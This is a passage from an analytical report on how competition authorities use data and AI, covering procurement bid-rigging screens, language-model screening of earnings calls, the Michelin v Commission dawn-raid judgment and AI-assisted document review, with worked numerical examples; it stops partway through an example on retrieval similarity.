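The ICN surveyed 120 competition agencies between November 2020 and February 2021, and 59 replied. Of these, 59% rated their level of digitalisation as high or very high for document management and archiving. Only 9% did so for automation, AI and machine learning, and 39% answered "none". In answer to a separate question, 34% said they already used some tool of this kind. These are self-assessments, and agencies with little to show may have been less inclined to reply.

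The same agencies expected the best return from digital investigative tools, which 71% named, compared with 41% for internal processes such as document management. They underrate how much the tools depend on those processes. One agency in the survey had screened procurement data since 2013 but found the data too sparse, so it mainly used its screens to check suspicions it already had from other sources.

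The survey no longer reflects what agencies use. Schrepel found that all 25 agencies that contributed to the Stanford project's 2025 report said they were using AI, compared with 34% in the survey. Different agencies volunteered for the two exercises, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. In 2021, agencies of all sizes most often cited a lack of money and staff time as obstacles. By 2026, the main obstacle in the 30 accounts that Schrepel and Ribera Martinez collected was access to data and the agreements needed to obtain it. Agencies wrote these accounts themselves and have some reason to name an external obstacle.

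### Errors, secrets and old records

If a search of the bed makers' documents for "intensive care" finds nothing, the phrase may not appear in them, or the program may have been unable to read some pages because they were scanned upside down. The search result is the same in both cases. An agency can check for missing or unreadable documents by comparing the number it received with the number in the index, and by listing any from which the program extracted no text.

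Integrity means that a document in the file is still the one the company handed over. Forensic staff commonly compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the document, and compare it with one computed later. Logs record who opened, added or changed what. According to Schrepel, agencies' systems commonly have such audit trails and several layers of access security. Mordelon, however, records how many times the parties viewed each case file, which can help to show that a company had the chance to read it but is little evidence of whether an official altered it.

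Some errors are in the labels officials gave past cases, rather than in the documents themselves. Suppose an official filed a merger of wheelchair makers under "no competing products" when the products did compete. A program that learns from past cases will treat that label as correct and may apply it to similar mergers, and its answers then join the archive used to train the next program. Brazil's competition authority described this loop in its account for Schrepel and Groza, warning that models used without revision can entrench the biases in their data. Lawyers are badly placed to notice such errors. Schrepel observed that when Lithuania's tools for detecting bid rigging ran into poor data, data scientists could see the problem, but it might well have stayed hidden from lawyers and the public.

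Business secrets complicate access by outsiders. Argentina first opened its remote system to merger cases, where the companies involved usually cooperate with each other and with the commission. Lawyers then asked for the same convenience in investigations of unlawful conduct. But the system let an authorised party examine every document on the electronic file, so one suspect could have read another's confidential papers. In 2023 the commission was testing a remedy, with confidential documents in a separate reserved file that only its case handlers could open. Hungary's authority gives access to case files through virtual data rooms, as Groza notes in *Leveraging Computational Tools in Antitrust Enforcement*. Both arrangements depend on somebody marking the right documents as confidential, and the software will faithfully disclose any that the person missed. (What parties have a right to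 see is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Secrecy rules also limit how an agency may use its own archive. Under Article 17 of the Merger Regulation, the Commission may use information it acquires only for the request, investigation or hearing concerned. An official on the bed case who remembers useful price data from an earlier wheelchair merger therefore can't copy them across and has to ask the company for them again. In a paper archive, separate folders largely enforced this rule. A search engine that indexes all cases removes that barrier, so access rights have to be set case by case. An agency that pools its data, as Ruiz-Tagle's roadmap recommends, has to settle those rights first.

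France's competition authority publishes a machine-readable set of more than 6,200 public documents dating back to 1988. The set is updated monthly and available under an open licence on the government's data portal and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Officials, companies and researchers can use it to build tools, including ones that answer questions about past decisions. Published decisions leave out business secrets, so these tools can draw on the authority's reasoning but often not on the figures behind it. Malaysia's authority uses a richer and more sensitive collection for its knowledge system, which covers over ten years of research and investigations and includes internal notes and minutes of meetings.

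How long to keep these records is harder to settle. EU data protection law generally allows an agency to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, but cartel investigators may need older records because a pattern of bids may emerge only over years. The British demolition cartel rigged bids between January 2013 and June 2018, and the authority fined its members in 2023. By then, a buyer that deleted losing bids after three years would have had none left from the cartel period.

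### Records that other bodies hold

That case also shows why an agency needs data on losing bids as well as winning ones. One firm sent a rival its pricing document with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this". The rival's offer was a cover bid, a bid meant to lose so that the tender looks competitive. Such a bid is the most telling evidence, and it is lost if the buyer keeps only the winning offer.

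*Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that the British state centrally collects and publishes data on contract awards but not on losing bids. The CMA has built a screening program called BRIT and has to obtain data for it one department at a time. Pilots with the departments for education, work and pensions, and justice have begun to produce leads. But detecting a cartel that sells to both schools and prisons may require combining their bid data, and a small public body may buy too little for its own data to show anything. Sarah Cardell (2026), the CMA's chief executive, wrote in a blog post of the same title that BRIT can't reach its potential without data on a larger scale.

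The authority is arguing for its own access to data, and its estimate of the cost of bid rigging deserves some caution. It estimates that rigging costs taxpayers £1 billion or more a year, assuming that it affects 2% of £400 billion in public purchasing and raises prices by 20%. These assumptions give a cost of roughly £1.3 billion. The 2% is a guess, as the authority more or less concedes, and the £400 billion includes contracts that were never open to competition. The comparison with other countries is stronger evidence, because it shows that states can collect these data. The table follows the CMA's account of those countries.

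| Country | Source of the bids | The competition authority's access |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Electronic procurement platforms, including failed bids | In operation since 2006; its system now connects to 16 platforms and covers 1,042 buyers |
| Portugal | A central portal; electronic procurement has been compulsory since 2008 | Access since 2018 |
| Spain | The national platform and individual buyers, including losing bids | The authority has built its own database from them |
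| Brazil | Public bodies and public databases | Public bodies supply data directly |
| Germany | A public procurement data service | A draft law of June 2026 would allow requests for data, and screening without prior suspicion |
| Britain | Individual departments | Pilots agreed with each department |

Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) can't yet screen all procurement data because it lacks the legal power. The government promised that power in September 2025 and consulted on legislation in 2026, according to the CCPC's web page *Identify cartels in public procurement*. In July the CCPC expected the law before the end of the year, according to MLex's *Irish law enabling procurement-data screening expected this year, watchdog says* (2026). Meanwhile, it is exploring a shared screening tool with European colleagues, which should cost each of them less.

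It helps if a competition authority asks early for the data it needs. One competition council, described in a country note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is advising the public procurement office on a database still under construction and has requested access once it works. Adding a field for losing bids at that stage takes little work compared with recovering them later from thousands of buyers. Since 2023, the OECD has recommended that states collect unsuccessful bids, contract amendments and identifiers for firms. The identifiers save the agency much of the name cleaning described above.

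An agreement with a buyer has to specify which fields the buyer sends, how often and in what format, who may see them and when the agency deletes them. It also needs a rule for handling suspicious results, since a procurement officer who asks a supplier about them may warn the cartel. The data must be kept secure because losing bids reveal what rivals charge, and a cartel that obtained them could check whether its members had kept to their collusive agreement. The CMA's approach is to keep commercially sensitive bids out of open publication and release them only to relevant authorities.

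Lorenzoni (2024), in *From the More Economic Approach to the More Digital and Data-Driven Approach*, proposes making data sharing a central part of competition enforcement, both from companies to authorities and among enforcers. EU law already allows the Commission and national authorities to exchange confidential information in cartel cases, but they may use it as evidence only on the subject for which the sender collected it. A common pool of data for screening every market would need a broader legal basis.

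Even complete procurement records would cover only purchases by public bodies. The demolition cartel also rigged bids for private clients, including for work at the London department store Selfridges, whose tenders would not appear in any government database. Schrepel warns that the availability of data is becoming a determining factor in what agencies choose to pursue. An agency that can search only public tenders will tend to find cartels among firms that supply public bodies.

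## Software that selects cases for investigation

An agency that holds data on losing bids as well as winning ones can look for cartels that nobody has reported. This matters more now that fewer cartel members come forward to seek leniency. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes this decline and expects the European Commission to rely more on data analysis instead. Most agencies start with bid rigging, which was the most common specific use of the new tools in the accounts that Schrepel examined from 25 agencies. Agencies with specialised programs for it included those in Australia, Japan, Lithuania, Pakistan, Slovenia and Spain.

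The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) divides screens into the usual two types, structural and behavioural. Structural screens search for markets in which a cartel would be easy to run, such as those with few sellers and near-identical products, while behavioural screens examine what firms do. Harrington and Imhof's *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* describes what to look for in data on firms' behaviour. A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition. A structural break is an abrupt change in the process that generates the data, which may mark the start or end of a cartel. A jump in the winning price for hospital beds while the price of steel stayed flat would be a possible structural break.

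### From four bids to a score

Two common markers can be calculated from the bids alone. The coefficient of variation measures how widely the bids in a tender are spread, and is their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) divided by their average. The relative distance compares the winner's lead with the spacing among the losers, and is the gap between the lowest and second-lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The table shows both calculations for two invented tenders for hospital beds, with bids in thousands of euros.

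| | Tender A | Tender B |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 500, 515, 560, 605 | 500, 540, 545, 550 |
| Average | 545 | 533.75 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| **Coefficient of variation** | 47.4 / 545 = 8.7% | 22.9 / 533.75 = 4.3% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 15 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 45 | 5 |
| **Relative distance** | 15 / 45 = 0.33 | 40 / 5 = 8 |

In tender B the losers bid 8%, 9% and 10% above the winner, much as the demolition firm told its rival to do. The bids are close together, so the coefficient of variation is half that of tender A. But the winning bid is well below the others, which makes the relative distance 24 times as high. Both results are consistent with a cartel. A firm that submits a cover bid doesn't need to work out its own costs, so it may pick a figure near the winner's. It also leaves a gap so that the chosen firm doesn't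 lose by accident.

An honest tender can look the same. If the three losers all buy their frames from one factory, their costs and their bids will be similar, and a competitor with a cheaper design could undercut all of them by €40,000. An agency therefore combines several measures, and a trained classifier decides how much each one should count. A very simple classifier might calculate

z = 1 − 50 × (coefficient of variation) + 0.5 × (relative distance)

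and convert z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Tender A gets a z of about −3.2 and a score of 0.04. Tender B gets 2.9 and a score of 0.95. The weights here (1, −50 and 0.5) are invented, whereas a real classifier learns them from labelled tenders. Most classifiers in this field use more measures and more flexible methods, such as a random forest, in which hundreds of small decision trees each classify the tender and the score is the share that call it rigged.

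Huber, an economist, combined statistical screens of this kind with machine learning to classify tenders in the Swiss construction sector as rigged or honest. The method correctly classified more than 80% of the tenders it had not been trained on. Its success rate differed between rigged and honest tenders, so Huber also examined the trade-off between false accusations and missed cartels. An agency makes this trade-off when it sets the score at which the program flags a tender.

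A classifier trained on bids from Swiss road builders may do worse on bids from Spanish ambulance companies, because cartels may divide up work in different ways. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) tested a graph attention network on a wider range of cases, covering 13 markets in seven countries. This type of model represents the data as points with links between them and learns how much weight to give each link, so it can use the relations among bids as well as the figures. Imhof works at the Swiss competition authority, so the research has a relatively short route to use in enforcement.

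### BRAVA, Cerebro and ERICCA

Spain's BRAVA (Bid-Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust) learns from labelled cases. The Spanish authority told the OECD that it started work on its procurement database in 2015. Losing bids were difficult to collect because they were often available only in documents attached to each tender. The authority's intelligence unit therefore wrote a program to read the attachments and turn the bids into structured data, according to an earlier OECD contribution. BRAVA also maps the links among firms, bids and individuals, which could reveal, for instance, that two supposed rivals share a director.

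For each result, BRAVA uses two techniques, LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. An official who looked up tender B would see that the relative distance contributed most to its score. Schrepel also describes a Spanish system of separate modules that each produce their own signal of collusion. The intelligence unit may use such signals in its tasks, which are to promote investigations on the authority's own initiative, add information to complaints, strengthen the evidence in open cases and help plan inspections.

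Brazil's Cerebro searches procurement documents for signs of collusion. It uses unsupervised machine learning, which groups similar items or picks out unusual ones without needing past tenders to be labelled as rigged or not. This suits an agency with few proven cartels to use as examples. But without labels, the program can only flag something as unusual, and an official has to work out whether it has anything to do with a cartel.

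ERICCA is the Catalan competition authority's neural network, which the authority trained on cartel data from Switzerland, Italy and Japan. Its full Catalan name, given in Cuatrecasas' *New ACCO guide lines for detecting collusion in public procurement*, translates roughly as "intelligent search tool for collusion in public procurement". Foreign data help a small authority that would otherwise have too few examples, but they make it more important to know how well a classifier works outside the countries its training data came from. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection of Bid Rigging Practices* described the authority's use of the tool as experimental.

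Schrepel calls BRAVA state of the art but gives no error rates for it or the other two. When agencies publish results, they tend to report the number of leads. Pakistan's market intelligence unit, for example, had identified more than 162 potential cases. We can't tell whether that is a good result without knowing how many of these were infringements and how many infringements the unit missed.

### What 1,350 flagged tenders are worth

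Two measures describe how well a screen performs. Recall is the share of rigged tenders that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged tenders that are rigged. Precision depends heavily on how common rigging is.

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 tenders, of which 500 (5%) are rigged. A screen with 80% recall flags 400 of the rigged tenders and misses 100. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 950 of the 9,500 honest tenders.

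| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged tenders, 400 are rigged, a precision of about 30%. The screen flags only one honest tender in ten, but honest tenders outnumber rigged ones by 19 to 1, so most of the flagged tenders are honest. If only 2% of tenders were rigged, the share that the British authority assumes for public spending, the same screen would flag 1,140, of which 160, or 14%, would be rigged.

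The same arithmetic affects how an official should read a score. If the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of rigged and honest tenders, its score of 0.95 for tender B is the correct probability of rigging only if half of all tenders are rigged. If only 5% are rigged, tender B has roughly an even chance of being honest.

Spending half a day on each flagged tender would take one official 675 working days, or about three years, so the official has to rank them. The best way to start is to look for firms that appear in several flagged tenders. A single flagged tender may be chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the same four firms bid in twelve flagged tenders and won three each. The official then looks for innocent reasons, such as a shared supplier or an unusual specification, preferably without questioning anyone who might warn the bidders.

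A second screen can help a lot if it uses different information. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would keep 320 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones from the 1,350, raising precision to 77%. Two screens that both rely on bid prices won't achieve this, because both will wrongly flag the three honest firms with a common supplier. Emails, company registers or a complaint from a buyer are more useful at this stage than a second price screen.

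The 8,650 tenders that the screen did not flag are harder to check. Only 100 of them are rigged, so an official who investigated 100 at random would expect to find about one. To measure the screen's recall properly, an agency would have to investigate thousands of apparently clean tenders, and few could justify the expense. In practice, agencies can only test a screen on cartels they already know about, which are the ones other methods found.

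### Searching what companies say

Some companies may coordinate in public. A chief executive who tells investors that the whole industry needs to cut capacity is also telling competitors, who can read the transcript the same day. Managers of listed companies make many such statements on earnings calls, where they present results and answer analysts' questions. The evidence is public, but there is far too much of it to read.

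In *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications*, Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026) credit Duso and co-authors (2025) with the first search of a large body of company announcements for collusion by language-processing software. Duso and co-authors drew up a dictionary of bigrams, or pairs of words, in which a company refers to its strategy or its competitors, such as "raise price" and "competitor should". A company's score for a quarter is the number of times these pairs occur. Azevedo and colleagues describe examples of suspicious statements that the method found, but measuring its precision and recall would require counting its mistakes.

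Azevedo and colleagues used a language model instead of a dictionary, and they counted its mistakes. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for signs that a company was trying to coordinate with competitors in 498,602 transcripts from 18,694 companies, which would take 43 years to listen to. The model scored each transcript from 0 to 100 and gave 4,360 of them at least 75. Because it can give different answers to the same question, they ran each of these transcripts through it ten more times. Only 600 averaged at least 75, so most of the original high scores were largely due to chance. An agency that ran such a model only once would have sent its officials about seven times as many transcripts as one that repeated the scoring.

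Harrington, an economist who has long studied cartels, then audited the 301 transcripts with the highest averages and found collusive content in 109, a precision of 36%. Most of the 109 concerned episodes that nobody had documented. In one, the head of Kirby, an American operator of tank barges, said "we need the industry to mirror our actions" and specified how much capacity still had to be removed. The transcript with the highest score, from a Canadian retailer, only described a past cartel, and the researchers removed it from the audit.

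The precision figure has some weaknesses. Harrington read only the passages the model had quoted, without its explanations, and knew that it had given every transcript a high score. The audit covered only the top half of the 600, and precision fell from 42% in the top third of that half to 32% in the bottom third. A transcript counted as correct if its content could help companies coordinate, whether or not any competitor responded.

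The researchers measured recall on 389 transcripts that experts had already rated, mostly from US airlines and the owner of the rental company U-Haul. The experts had rated 135 of them collusive. The first query flagged 42 of these (31%), and only 17 (13%) were still flagged after the query was repeated. The researchers had also used this sample to choose their model and instructions, which if anything raised the measured recall. But companies that coordinate through earnings calls tend to do so repeatedly, and an agency needs only one flagged transcript to start reading a company's others, so recall for whole episodes should be higher than 13%.

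After the repeats, the screen wrongly flagged only one of the 254 innocent transcripts in the sample, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Azevedo and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 64%, but they mean the share of flagged transcripts that were innocent. The two figures are compatible because collusive statements are rare, the same reason as in the tender example. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini, which is several generations old, but the rarity of collusive statements will keep their precision well below their accuracy too.

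### Michelin v Commission

The European Commission had already used a search of this kind to choose the targets of a real investigation. On 10 January 2024 it ordered the French tyre maker Michelin to submit to an unannounced inspection, or dawn raid. It suspected the main manufacturers of coordinating the prices of new replacement tyres for cars and trucks, partly through public statements. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, officials visited Michelin's offices between January and March, copied the contents of laptops and telephones, and questioned several people. Michelin challenged the order in the General Court, which ruled on 9 July 2025 in case T-188/24.

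The Commission explained its method only in its defence. It had identified the tyre industry without a complaint or confession, by searching several hundred thousand transcripts of earnings calls for two sets of bigrams, or word pairs. It had bought the transcripts, which covered many industries and regions, from a financial data provider. Nearly 100 of the bigrams concerned strategic decisions, and more than 400 concerned what competitors were doing or would do. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* gives "price discipline" and "industry following" as examples. About half of the calls contained none of the bigrams. Goodwin reports that the large tyre makers' calls ranked among the top five or ten in the collection.

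Officials then read the tyre makers' calls themselves, including some that the search had not flagged, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. They noted phrases such as "we want to send a signal" and remarks about how competitors should set prices. The timing also seemed suspicious. Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking?* (2025) cites a passage in the judgment on how talk of price increases came when energy and raw material costs were rising, and talk against price cuts came when those costs fell. In a competitive market, lower costs should push prices down.

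The judgment on the EU Commission's dawn raids describes a count of word pairs from a fixed list, done by the simplest kind of rule-based software. Anyone with the list and the transcripts could repeat the count. Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust dawn raids* nevertheless attributes the raids to AI.

Michelin argued that the choice of industry was arbitrary, because the word pairs were common in business and nothing showed that other industries used them less. It also said its managers had made the statements in reply to analysts, whom a listed company can't simply ignore. The General Court rejected these arguments. It found that the Commission had used the count only to identify the industry as a possible problem, and that the officials' reading was the "decisive factor", as quoted by LexBlog. A duty to inform investors does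 not exempt a company from cartel law. Innocent explanations might well exist, but the Commission would have to address them only if it later accused Michelin of an infringement.

Before it raids a company, the Commission must have "sufficiently serious indicia" of an infringement, meaning indications strong enough to make its suspicion plausible. They don't have to prove the infringement, and the court weighs them together. The inspection order must state what the Commission suspects and what it is looking for, but it doesn't have to list the indicia. Michelin's complaint that the order gave inadequate reasons therefore also failed.

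Michelin won on one point, which concerned an earlier period that the order covered in addition to the main one. The Commission admitted at the hearing that it had found no suspicious statements from the earlier period. It relied on later calls in which managers looked back on how they had handled past increases in raw material costs. The court held that these recollections did not reveal intentions about future prices and so did not support a suspicion of signalling. It also took into account that the Commission had searched both periods with the same method and found suspicious statements only in the main one. It annulled the order for the earlier period as arbitrary and as a breach of Michelin's right to respect for its home and communications, which companies also have under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

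The Commission therefore can't use the material it seized about that period, according to Rubber Journal Asia's *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids*. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025) reports that Michelin did not intend to appeal and puts the dividing line at 16 January 2019, though Goodwin describes the dates as confidential. The investigation continued. In June 2024 the Commission had also raided a consultancy that it suspected of helping to organise the coordination, according to its *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation* (2024). No charges against the tyre makers had become public by late 2026, so there is still no ruling on whether the flagged statements broke the law.

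Later judgments have not changed the position on software. In a case brought by the drinks company Red Bull (T-306/23), the General Court accepted a competitor's detailed 80-page complaint as sufficient grounds for a raid. Red Bull has appealed in case C-865/25 P (MLex, *Red Bull sees appeal against European Commission raid published*, 2026). A second Red Bull judgment, in April 2026, dealt only with who pays when officials continue an inspection in Brussels (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Antitrust investigations*, 2026).

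### From a flag to a dawn raid

*Michelin* allows the Commission to choose an industry by software and raid its companies based on what officials then read. It doesn't settle whether a score alone could justify a raid. A bid-rigging classifier's score would be harder to defend in court than the tyre companies' calls were. The judges could read "we want to send a signal" and decide whether the Commission's interpretation was plausible, but they couldn't assess a score of 0.95 without knowing about the training data and the false-positive rate. An agency whose flags are right 30% of the time would be unwise to use a flag as its only ground for a raid.

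Mistakes at this stage place a heavy burden on the company. In the Red Bull case, officials took five terabytes of data from the premises and requested another 16.6 terabytes, and the Commission expected the analysis to last at least six months. Under EU law, the Commission can order such an inspection without a judge's warrant. The courts review the grounds fully afterwards if the company sues.

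The part of the case that Michelin won means that once an agency has searched a period systematically, finding nothing counts against it. An investigator who had read a few calls by chance could have said that more evidence might exist, but the Commission could not, because it had searched everything. Agencies should therefore record what their screens failed to find, and companies will want to ask for those records.

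The manual review may also not have been fully independent. The officials who read the tyre calls knew why they were reading them, and people who expect to find signals may find them. The Commission replied that its reviews of other industries had not turned up similar statements. Maria Jaspers, its head of cartel enforcement, later said that the tyre makers had stood out because they shared strategic information without a legitimate incentive (Hirst, 2025, *Tire sector probe doesn't signal wider problem with earnings calls*). Harrington's audit is somewhat reassuring, because he knew that every transcript had a high score and still rejected nearly two thirds of them. But he is only one expert, and he had no case to build. A later section covers how well ordinary officials check a machine's output.

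Complaints and confessions, the usual alternatives to software, have their own biases. A competitor that complains wants to harm its rival, and a cartel member that confesses wants to escape a fine. Selecting cases with a list of word pairs avoids these biases, although people can still choose the pairs badly.

### Who can examine the search

Someone chose the 500 or so word pairs that count as suspicious. Michelin could dispute that choice only because it went to court, where the Commission described its method. The General Court gave Michelin two opportunities to comment in writing. According to LexBlog, the Commission has carried out more than 40 dawn raids since 2015, but companies have brought only eight challenges. Companies that a screen flags and officials then clear will probably never learn that they were flagged.

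Agencies have a good argument for some secrecy, because managers could avoid the phrases on the Commission's list if the Commission published it. The General Court accepted that an inspection order can leave out the Commission's evidence, because the law has to balance the company's defence with the need for an effective investigation, though an agency must give fuller reasons with a final decision. The argument is much weaker for keeping information from a judge or an outside auditor bound to confidentiality. An agency could show either of them the list, the cut-off score and the results for industries it did not pursue.

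Explanations such as BRAVA's are meant to help with more complex models. Schrepel doubts that they help enough, because they may rationalise a score after the fact without revealing its real cause, and lawyers can't readily evaluate them. Schrepel concedes that an investigator's intuition was never easy to examine either, though it operated within a legal framework that everybody understood. I would add that a defence expert can run a thousand honest tenders through a classifier and count the false alarms, though only with access to the classifier, whereas nobody can test an investigator's hunch this way.

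### Offences that leave data behind

Screens may also change which offences an agency pursues. The *Computational Antitrust Within Agencies 3rd Annual Report* (2024) identified bid-rigging detection as the first trend in contributions from 16 agencies, and it was still the leading use a year later. Bid rigging leaves records of the date, the bidders and each bidder's price, whereas a dominant company that pressures a retailer not to stock a rival's product leaves nothing comparable. Schrepel warns that an agency's tools, as well as the data it can get, may come to determine its priorities, which would be a form of "algorithmic capture".

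The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it concerns tools rather than the cases that agencies open. Showing a drift would require comparing the cases opened before and after agencies began screening, and allowing for changes in the law and in staff. Bid rigging is also a serious offence, so a rise in such cases might simply correct earlier neglect. Priorities were not neutral before screening either, because an agency that relies on leniency finds the cartels whose members fall out or become afraid, and may never hear about the stable ones.

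Some agencies look beyond tenders. Chile's authority has so far collected over 360,000 articles from more than fifteen digital news outlets, and plans to train a program to flag those related to cartels. Colombia's BÚHO system sends officials a weekly selection of headlines. MLex reports that the European Commission is conducting a large exercise on companies' pricing algorithms, which has already raised some "red flags". News also has gaps, because journalists write little about markets such as industrial valves, but these differ from the gaps in procurement data. An agency can also reserve some staff for complaints that no program could have generated.

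### How companies adapt

A cartel that knows about the two markers can easily evade them. The firms behind tender B could keep the winning bid at €500,000 and submit cover bids of €515,000, €560,000 and €605,000 instead of €540,000, €545,000 and €550,000. The buyer would pay the same inflated price, and the figures would be identical to those of tender A, which scored 0.04.

Keeping this up is harder, because the firms would have to vary their bids convincingly over dozens of tenders without knowing which other measures the agency uses, while still deciding who wins. Every extra instruction is another message that investigators may find or a disgruntled employee may hand over. The cartel also can't alter the bids it submitted before it learned about screening, which is one more reason for buyers to keep old records. Even so, an agency should expect a classifier to get worse as cartels adapt,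 and should retrain it on recent cases.

Law firms are already advising companies on how to adapt their language on earnings calls. Squire Patton Boggs advise replacing language that could suggest signalling with "antitrust-sensitive phrasing", and Ashurst's *General Court* lists the phrases that the Commission found suspicious and suggests caution in using them. If managers stop telling competitors what to do, the screen has worked as a deterrent, but a fixed list of bigrams will miss the same message in other words. A language model that reads whole passages has a better chance of detecting it, although competitors will always understand such messages better than a program that doesn't know the industry.

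Companies may also start communicating through another channel. Azevedo and colleagues cite Bourveau and co-authors (2020), who found that companies disclosed more commercial information to investors, including in earnings calls, as leniency programmes spread and secret cartels became riskier. Closer surveillance of earnings calls could push some back to private contacts. Screens of public statements would no longer detect those companies, but a private agreement on prices is easier to prove once an agency finds it, and any member can still confess.

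## AI that reads evidence, finds precedents and drafts

The companies report the bed merger themselves, so officials don't have to screen for it, but they are short of time. They have 25 working days for the first phase and, if the case goes further, 40,000 internal emails and reports to search. AI can rank those documents, find earlier decisions on similar facts, and draft text for the officials to correct. Agencies have only recently begun to use language models for this. *Computational Antitrust Within Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2024) describes them as entering daily operations gradually.

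### Ranking 40,000 documents

The established method for finding relevant documents is what lawyers call technology-assisted review. Officials read a sample of the documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns which words go with which label, then scores the remaining documents and ranks them. In the version known as continuous active learning, officials then read the highest-ranked documents, and the program adds their new labels to its training data and ranks the rest again. They stop when new batches contain almost no relevant documents.

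*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) explains that researchers judge such a search by what it finds within a "judging budget", the number of documents that people have time to assess. Suppose that 2,000 of the 40,000 documents are relevant. If officials have time to read 2,000 and 1,400 of those are relevant, recall (the share of relevant documents found) and precision (the share of documents read that are relevant) are both 70%. If they read 5,000 and find 1,800, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 36%. An agency should usually prefer the second result, because reading an irrelevant email wastes a minute, but missing a relevant one may lose the only evidence that the bed makers feared a start-up.

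In a real case, officials don't know that there are 2,000 relevant documents. They can estimate the number by reading a random sample of the 35,000 documents they left unread. If 6 documents in a sample of 1,000 are relevant, about 210 relevant documents remain unread and recall is close to 90%. Because the estimate is based on only six documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 80 to 460 missed documents, or recall between 80% and 96%. An agency can learn far less about what a tender screen misses, because investigating an unflagged tender may take months.

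A language model can do the ranking without labelled examples. An official describes what counts as relevant, for instance any document in which a manager compares the two companies' beds or discusses a competitor's plans, and the model applies the description to each document. This method is also cheap. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), a small trade survey of the market for searching electronic documents in legal disputes, reports that 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both methods put review by generative AI in a lower price band per document than review by lawyers on site. The survey did not measure the quality of the review.

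Classifiers tend to miss documents that don't resemble the labelled ones. If managers called the start-up "Heron" and no labelled email used that name, the emails about Heron will rank low. Language models depend less on vocabulary, but they apply the same instruction to every document, so one careless phrase can cause errors across all 40,000. If the instruction is to find emails about "competitors", the model may reject every email about a start-up that has not yet sold a bed. An official could discover this by searching the rejected emails for the start-up's name, but only an official who knows the market would think to do so.

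Human reviewers also miss things. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) cites a 2011 article by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, which concluded that technology-assisted review can be more effective and more efficient than exhaustive manual review. People disagree about which documents are relevant, which limits what any accuracy figure can mean. If two experienced officials agree on only 80% of documents, a program that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be as good as the other official.

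Several agencies now use or test such tools. Lithuania's competition council has piloted a review platform that, according to Groza, can perform "contextual, emotional, and behavioral analysis" and detect different types of cartels. An angry email may be worth reading early, but emotion seems a weak guide because managers who have just fixed a price can be cheerful. Schrepel reports that Austria's authority uses language models to help it work with evidence in foreign languages and is looking into similar tools for seized files. Translation adds errors. The German word *Absprache*, for example, can mean an illegal agreement between bidders or an ordinary arrangement about a meeting, and an official who reads only the English version won't know that the translator, human or machine, had to choose between the two meanings.

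In the United States, an official of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said in May 2026 that the Division was using AI to detect and investigate anticompetitive conduct, according to a report by the news service MLex cited in ComplexDiscovery (2026). The Division had not disclosed its methods. Companies often use similar software to decide which documents to hand over. If a company's program finds 80% of the relevant documents and the Division's program finds 80% of the ones it receives, officials will see 64% of them. ComplexDiscovery expects each side to ask the other about training data, tuning and false positives.

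In the bed case, an official should read every document that may end up in the decision, together with the messages before and after it, because a message such as "Fine, as we discussed" is useless without them. Ranking documents is the easiest of AI's tasks to supervise, because all the originals are still there and the program has only changed the order in which people read them.

### Answering questions from past decisions

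An official may then want to know whether intensive care beds and ordinary ward beds have ever counted as one market. A language model could answer from what it learned in training, but *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) points out that such knowledge is static and sometimes wrong. A model trained last summer contains nothing about the Commission's new merger guidelines. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches relevant documents, and the model answers from those.

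The system splits every decision in the archive in advance into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because whole decisions are too long and too varied to compare with a question. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors and the text in an index. When the official asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too, retrieves the passages with the closest vectors, and gives them to the language model with an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite each one.

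A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Real vectors have hundreds of entries with no obvious meaning. The vectors in this invented example have two, one for how far a text concerns hospital beds and one for how far it concerns market definition. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and all three passages come from the same earlier decision.

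| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The merging companies argue that all hospital beds form one market | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| A description of how factories make beds | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| The Commission concludes that it can leave the exact definition open | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

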